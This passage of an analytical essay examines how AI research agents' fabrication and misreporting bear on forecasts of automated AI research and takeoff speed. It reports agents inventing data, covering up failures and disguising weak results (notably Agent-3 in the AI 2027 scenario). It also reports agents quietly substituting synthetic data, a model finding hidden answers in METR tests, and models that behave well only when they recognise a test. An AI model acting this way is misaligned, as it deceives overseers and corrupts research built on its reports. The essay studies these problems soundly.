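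Astra's improvement on the integrity check is probably mostly real. The check didn't depend on the model's reasoning, and most faults in earlier models' papers were misdescriptions of real work. To hide a misdescription, an agent would have to forge code or logs, which is usually more work than correcting the description. But Astra may be less careful in everyday use, without written rules for honest reporting.

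Better behaviour in one model also doesn't guarantee better behaviour in the next. A company might decide not to use a new model that behaved unreliably, and counts of false reports wouldn't include that loss.

To check whether training had really reduced fabrication, a company could take random samples of reports from before and after the training and repeat the main experiment in each report. It would also need to compare the reports with logs that the agents can't edit, because a repeated experiment can confirm a result the original agent only guessed. With 200 reports in each sample and a false-report rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish the two outcomes in the table.

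Testing agents on impossible tasks would take less work. A company could ask for an analysis of data that the agent doesn't have and count how often the agent claims success. Every such claim would be false, so the company wouldn't need a detector. Siow and colleagues cite a study in which models given infeasible tasks generated synthetic substitutes, sometimes without disclosing it. The tasks would have to look like ordinary work, since a model that recognized the test might behave well only during the test. The company would also have to keep the results out of training, or its agents could learn to pass this test too.

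## What takeoff forecasts assume and how new evidence should move them

News that agents fabricate less should change a forecast only if the forecaster had not already allowed for it. Forecasters can give misreporting its own parameter, use a trend that already reflects its effects, describe it without estimating its effects, or leave it out. Burtsev's χ comes closest to a separate parameter, but it combines false results with every other loss between an improvement in AI and its use in research. The main forecasts mostly describe misreporting without estimating its effects or use trends that already reflect them.

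### Forecasts that describe misreporting but don't cost it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Agent-3, one generation of its research agents, covers up evidence of failure and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, and the scenario leaves open whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

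Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore expected research agents to fabricate, and they foresaw how hard it would be to tell whether fabrication had fallen or was only better hidden. But the passage is about whether people can control Agent-3, and it does not estimate how much research is lost to fabrication. Agent-3 still speeds up algorithmic progress about fourfold. Someone who accepts this scenario has little reason to expect faster progress when fabrication falls, because the scenario already includes that fall.

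Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They write that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and "misrepresent their work", so people have to step in.

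Their main text discusses four things that could slow the explosion: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. Misreporting isn't listed separately, but it could fall under several of these, since a false result wastes compute, for example, and checking research may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, so their argument is compatible with this possibility, but they don't estimate it.

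Their forecast for what happens after full automation depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise to ten times today's in about 18 months.

A constant rate of false results would not change whether r is above 1, but a rising rate could push the lower estimate of 1.2 below 1. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the automated workforce, but the new work is harder to check and the usable share of the workforce's output falls by an eighth. Usable research then grows by a factor of only 1.75. The effective value of r falls from 1.2 to 0.97, just too low for acceleration, or from 1.9 to 1.5, still high enough. This would be a steep decline in reliability,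 since the usable share would halve after about five doublings.

### Forecasts that absorb it in a trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now uses a quantitative model. The version in *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, partly because its estimates of the speed-ups before that point were smaller. Its milestone for coding is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

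The milestone includes reliability by definition, because a company would be unlikely to lay off its engineers if it could not trust its agents' reports. But forecasters can't extrapolate a company's trust directly, so they have to extrapolate something measurable and decide what value of it corresponds to the milestone.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead originally based their forecasts on METR's time horizons. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they said this approach had "huge weaknesses", one of which is that no finite time horizon may correspond to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They take the speed-up minus 1, estimate how long that takes to double, and continue the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

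This method can estimate how much agents' honesty affects the forecast date. Greenblatt's estimates of the engineering speed-up rose from 1.4 at the start of 2026 to 1.6 in April. The speed-up minus 1 therefore rose from 0.4 to 0.6, which implies a doubling time of about five months. If removing all misreporting would have raised the April figure to 1.8, as in the earlier hypothetical, the forecast date would be about two months earlier. Even that could be an overestimate, because the trend may already include some improvement in reliability.

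In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. They had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4% even in their most aggressive earlier forecast.

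Their new dates come from several methods that account for misreporting to different degrees. Extrapolating from staff-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. Those reports reflect losses from false results that staff noticed, but not from the ones they missed. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation gives late 2027, and this date depends on how far supervisors trust the agents. Restricting the full model to scenarios that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. That estimate is based on improvements in the AI models, so it should already include most losses from false results, noticed or not.

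Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the company's own records and, according to Chan and colleagues, reports that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This measure excludes work that reviewers rejected but includes work with false claims that they missed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes the essay's three scenarios: progress stalls, people keep choosing the research directions while AI makes the work more efficient, or AI takes over the whole process. Misreporting matters even in the second scenario, because people choose directions partly based on what agents tell them.

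Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts at the point where AI can do all AI research. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than a year. Their model's three main inputs are the initial speed-up, the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A forecaster who expects unreliable agents can choose a lower initial speed-up, but has to raise it if the agents improve.

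### What time horizons include and what they miss

Time-horizon forecasts already reflect some of the effect of misreporting. If an agent invents a result and the scorer notices, the run counts as a failure and the measured horizon gets shorter. As models fabricate less, their horizons get longer, so anyone who extrapolates the trend assumes that some of this improvement will continue.

How much of fabrication's effect a forecast includes depends on the success rate it uses. Suppose a model that never misreports succeeds on 50% of ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, and its success rate follows METR's usual S-shaped curve. If it instead invented the result in a tenth of the runs it would otherwise have completed, its 50% horizon would fall from 10 hours to 7.7 hours and its 80% horizon from 2 hours to about 54 minutes. The 80% horizon would fall by a larger proportion because a model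 that already fails some tasks for other reasons can fail few more and still meet that standard.

If time horizons double every four months, eliminating these fabrications would bring a forecast based on the 50% horizon forward by about a month and a half, and one based on the 80% horizon forward by about four and a half months. The AI Futures Project used the 80% horizon in April, so its forecast was fairly sensitive to reliability.

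An honest failure and a false claim of success lower an agent's time horizon equally. Suppose two agents each succeed on 50 of 100 eight-hour tasks, but one admits all its failures and the other claims success every time. Both have a 50% time horizon of about eight hours. In a company without an automatic scorer, the first agent delivers 50 good results, while the second delivers 100 results, half of them false. If each check takes two hours, checking takes 100 hours for the first agent's results and 200 for the second's. If nobody checks the second agent's results, 50 false ones go into later work.

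The difference matters more as forecasts extend to longer projects. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. A project of that length might produce dozens of intermediate results with no answer key to check them against, so an agent could have the required time horizon on scored tasks and still be hard to use on such a project.

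### The case that verification will limit takeoff

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, expect fast progress on research whose success is easy to verify, such as making existing systems more efficient. They don't think this will lead to explosive progress across AI research. By Amdahl's law, even if AI sped up 90% of the work a hundredfold, research as a whole would speed up only about ninefold.

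Their most persuasive point is that a bottleneck can stay hidden until progress reaches it. It was not clear how much good training environments mattered until companies found them useful for training reasoning models, or how much energy supply mattered until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Misreporting could follow the same pattern. A false report may waste an afternoon while people direct the research, but the same error rate could do much more damage once agents choose experiments based on other agents' reports.

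*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification", because an AI system that improves itself needs some signal to tell which changes are improvements. The most impressive results so far, such as new mathematical constructions and faster computer code, come from systems in which a program scores every attempt. Results are weaker when the signal is another model's assessment.

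Adding more AI judges may not solve this. When the same model produces and judges the work, it tends to make the same mistakes in both roles, and training can reward the errors it is most confident about. In one experiment cited by the survey, models criticized their own work for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add new content again.

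Models are also poor judges of which research is worth doing. Another test in the survey used 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had rated for soundness, and all twelve leading models tended to overrate them. An agent that overrates a plan may waste as much computing time as one that invents a result, and an integrity check would not catch the misjudgment.

The strongest argument for a slower takeoff would apply even if agents stopped lying. Their honesty would remove one source of bad information, but AI research would still need a reliable way to judge ideas that have no score. Until it had one, people would have to do the judging, and their speed would limit the pace of research.

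The survey's evidence for this is suggestive at best. It describes the link between verification and self-improvement as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, and it can't cover work that AI companies don't publish. It also includes a partial counterexample, an automated system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention and placed 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Midway through, the system detected that its own development score kept reaching new highs while its results on the external target did not improve, and it began to treat high development scores as a warning sign. So an AI system can sometimes repair its own measure of progress, although this one had an external score to compare it with.

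### The reply that companies will solve it in time

AI companies have strong reasons to fix misreporting before it slows them down. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage. For the same reasons, companies will probably invest heavily in making their research agents reliable. If a quick rerun shows that an agent's claim about a training method is false, the company can discard the claim and train its agents not to make such claims.

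Lermen (2026) adds in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that a model can't fake high performance on tasks with known answers, which makes it easier to train for capabilities than for safety. The first claim is too strong, since GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden answers in METR's tests. But companies can usually fix a test that leaks answers once they know about it, and they have no comparable fix for a misleading safety argument.

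METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence for this reply. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on its version of the ECI as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Fabricated experiments don't improve the next model, so this rate already reflects any losses from misreporting. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next year.

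This makes it unlikely that misreporting currently prevents acceleration, at least at Anthropic. But it doesn't show how much faster the company would progress with perfectly honest agents. Researchers there mainly use AI as an assistant, so people still catch some of the false results that a fully automated process would have to catch without them.

METR's estimate is also very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the overall acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its conclusion about them.

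Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

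Checks that use few resources will also have to be almost entirely automatic. Lermen estimates that in a day, 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while 1,000 people working full-time could read about 100 million words. He adds that people check automated work less carefully once the first few results are right.

If reviewers relax as AI agents become more honest, about as many false reports could get through as before. If 20 of every 100 reports are false and reviewers catch 90% of them, two get through. If only five are false but reviewers catch half, two or three get through. Competition could make this worse by rewarding companies that skip slow checks.

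So the reply is convincing for research with a clear score, and such research may be enough to keep AI progress accelerating for some time. It is weaker for choosing research directions and for showing that a model is safe, where companies would struggle to measure whether they had solved the problem.

### How far a forecast should move

The same evidence can justify a large update for one person and none for another. METR's report moved the AI Futures forecasts by a year or more in some cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), made only minor changes because he already expected something similar. Toner and colleagues had warned that new data might not settle the debate, because people with different views also make different assumptions about how AI research works.

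*Into the Unknown* found that nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's 15 papers failed the integrity check, compared with four of GPT-6 Astra's 15. A forecaster who expected each new model to halve the failure rate would have predicted four or five failures for Astra, so its result is no reason to change the forecast. A forecaster who expected no improvement should be surprised by five fewer failures, although 15 papers per model is a small sample.

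Suppose a forecaster did not expect the improvement. The change in the expected arrival date of automated AI research is then roughly

chance that misreporting is the binding limit × years saved if it is solved × chance that the evidence carries over to hard-to-check work

This illustration assumes a 30% chance that misreporting is a bottleneck, two years saved if it is solved, and a 50% chance that the evidence carries over. The expected saving is 0.3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.3 years, or between three and four months. The answer changes a lot with each input.

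| Chance that misreporting binds | Years saved if solved | Chance that the evidence carries over | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 50% | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 2 | 50% | 1.2 months |
| 60% | 2 | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 30% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.9 months |
| 30% | 4 | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 30% | 2 | 20% | 1.4 months |
| 30% | 2 | 80% | 5.8 months |

The expected change ranges from about four days, with the lowest value of every input, to almost two years, with the highest values. Most of the disagreement about how much falling fabrication matters is therefore probably about these inputs, not the test results.

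The 0.3 years is also an average of two outcomes. With the original inputs, there is a 15% chance that automated research arrives two years earlier and an 85% chance that its date doesn't change. The forecaster should therefore give more weight to early dates rather than move every date a few months earlier.

Improvement that a forecaster already expected should not change the forecast. If new evidence raises the forecaster's probability that agents will become honest on hard-to-check work in time from 30% to 50%, only the extra 20 percentage points count, and the forecast changes by 0.3 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.12 years, or about six weeks. The same applies to forecasts that extrapolate time horizons or engineers' speed-ups, since these trends already include past gains in reliability.

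The evidence from *Into the Unknown* may not carry over to research inside an AI company. Its agents worked under written rules for honest reporting, on problems that scientists had already defined. A company might ask an agent why a training run failed or whether an idea deserves a thousand times more compute, and there may be no rubric for either question. The most relevant evidence would be a random audit of such work inside a company. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* suggests watching for AI systems that can reliably judge research directions, which would be more informative to forecasters than another rise in benchmark scores.

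Solving misreporting speeds up full automation only if misreporting would otherwise be the last obstacle. Suppose full automation needs honest reports (expected in 2031), good research judgement (2030) and enough compute (2028). Automation then arrives in 2031. If companies solve misreporting in 2029, automation arrives in 2030, only one year sooner, because it still requires better judgement. If judgement would not have been good enough until 2032, they gain nothing. The reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that poor judgement limited those two projects more than misreporting did.

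Compute complicates this, because misreporting wastes it. Researchers disagree about whether extra AI labour can make up for scarce compute. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes a study of four leading AI companies in which two models led to opposite conclusions. If extra labour can't make up for scarce compute, thousands of extra agents would add little, but agents that stopped wasting experiments on false leads would still help.

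Multiplying the three inputs treats them as independent, which they probably aren't. Misreporting is most likely to bind in work that is hard to check, where the current evidence is also least likely to carry over. If the evidence has a 25% chance of carrying over when misreporting binds, the estimate falls from 3.6 months to 1.8.

The time saved also depends on when the forecaster expects automation to arrive. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so better honesty can't bring it forward by two years. If better honesty could save at most three months, the change would be 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.5 years, or about two weeks.

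A forecast of 2027 implicitly assumes that companies will soon solve misreporting or find that it doesn't matter much, so bad news should move the forecast more than good news. If new evidence added 20 percentage points to the chance that misreporting would cause a two-year delay, the expected date would be almost five months later.

### Arrival dates and takeoff speed

These calculations are about when AI can do nearly all AI research. Falling fabrication can affect the speed of the takeoff that follows differently.

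If automation is defined as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers, the company must already trust them by then, so better honesty would help less during the takeoff itself. If 90% of the agents' output is usable at that point, perfect reliability would shorten the takeoff by only about a tenth. But a company could replace its human researchers too early because it believed false reports. Automation would then appear to arrive sooner, and the takeoff would be slower than expected.

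Delaying full automation could make the takeoff faster. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold each year. If misreporting delayed full automation by two years and a company's compute grew at that rate, the company would start its takeoff with about 11 times as much compute and could run more agents and experiments from the first day. Solving misreporting early could therefore lead to an earlier but slower takeoff. However, improvements made during a delay would also leave fewer easy ones for the takeoff, which would tend to slow it.

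The time that checks take matters more as research gets faster. A one-week check barely lengthens a three-month development cycle but adds 50% to a two-week one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takeoff speed depends crucially on the length of this cycle. If agents became honest enough for companies to drop such checks safely, this could affect takeoff speed much more than the arrival date. Companies that kept the checks to guard against other kinds of misbehaviour would not get this extra speed.
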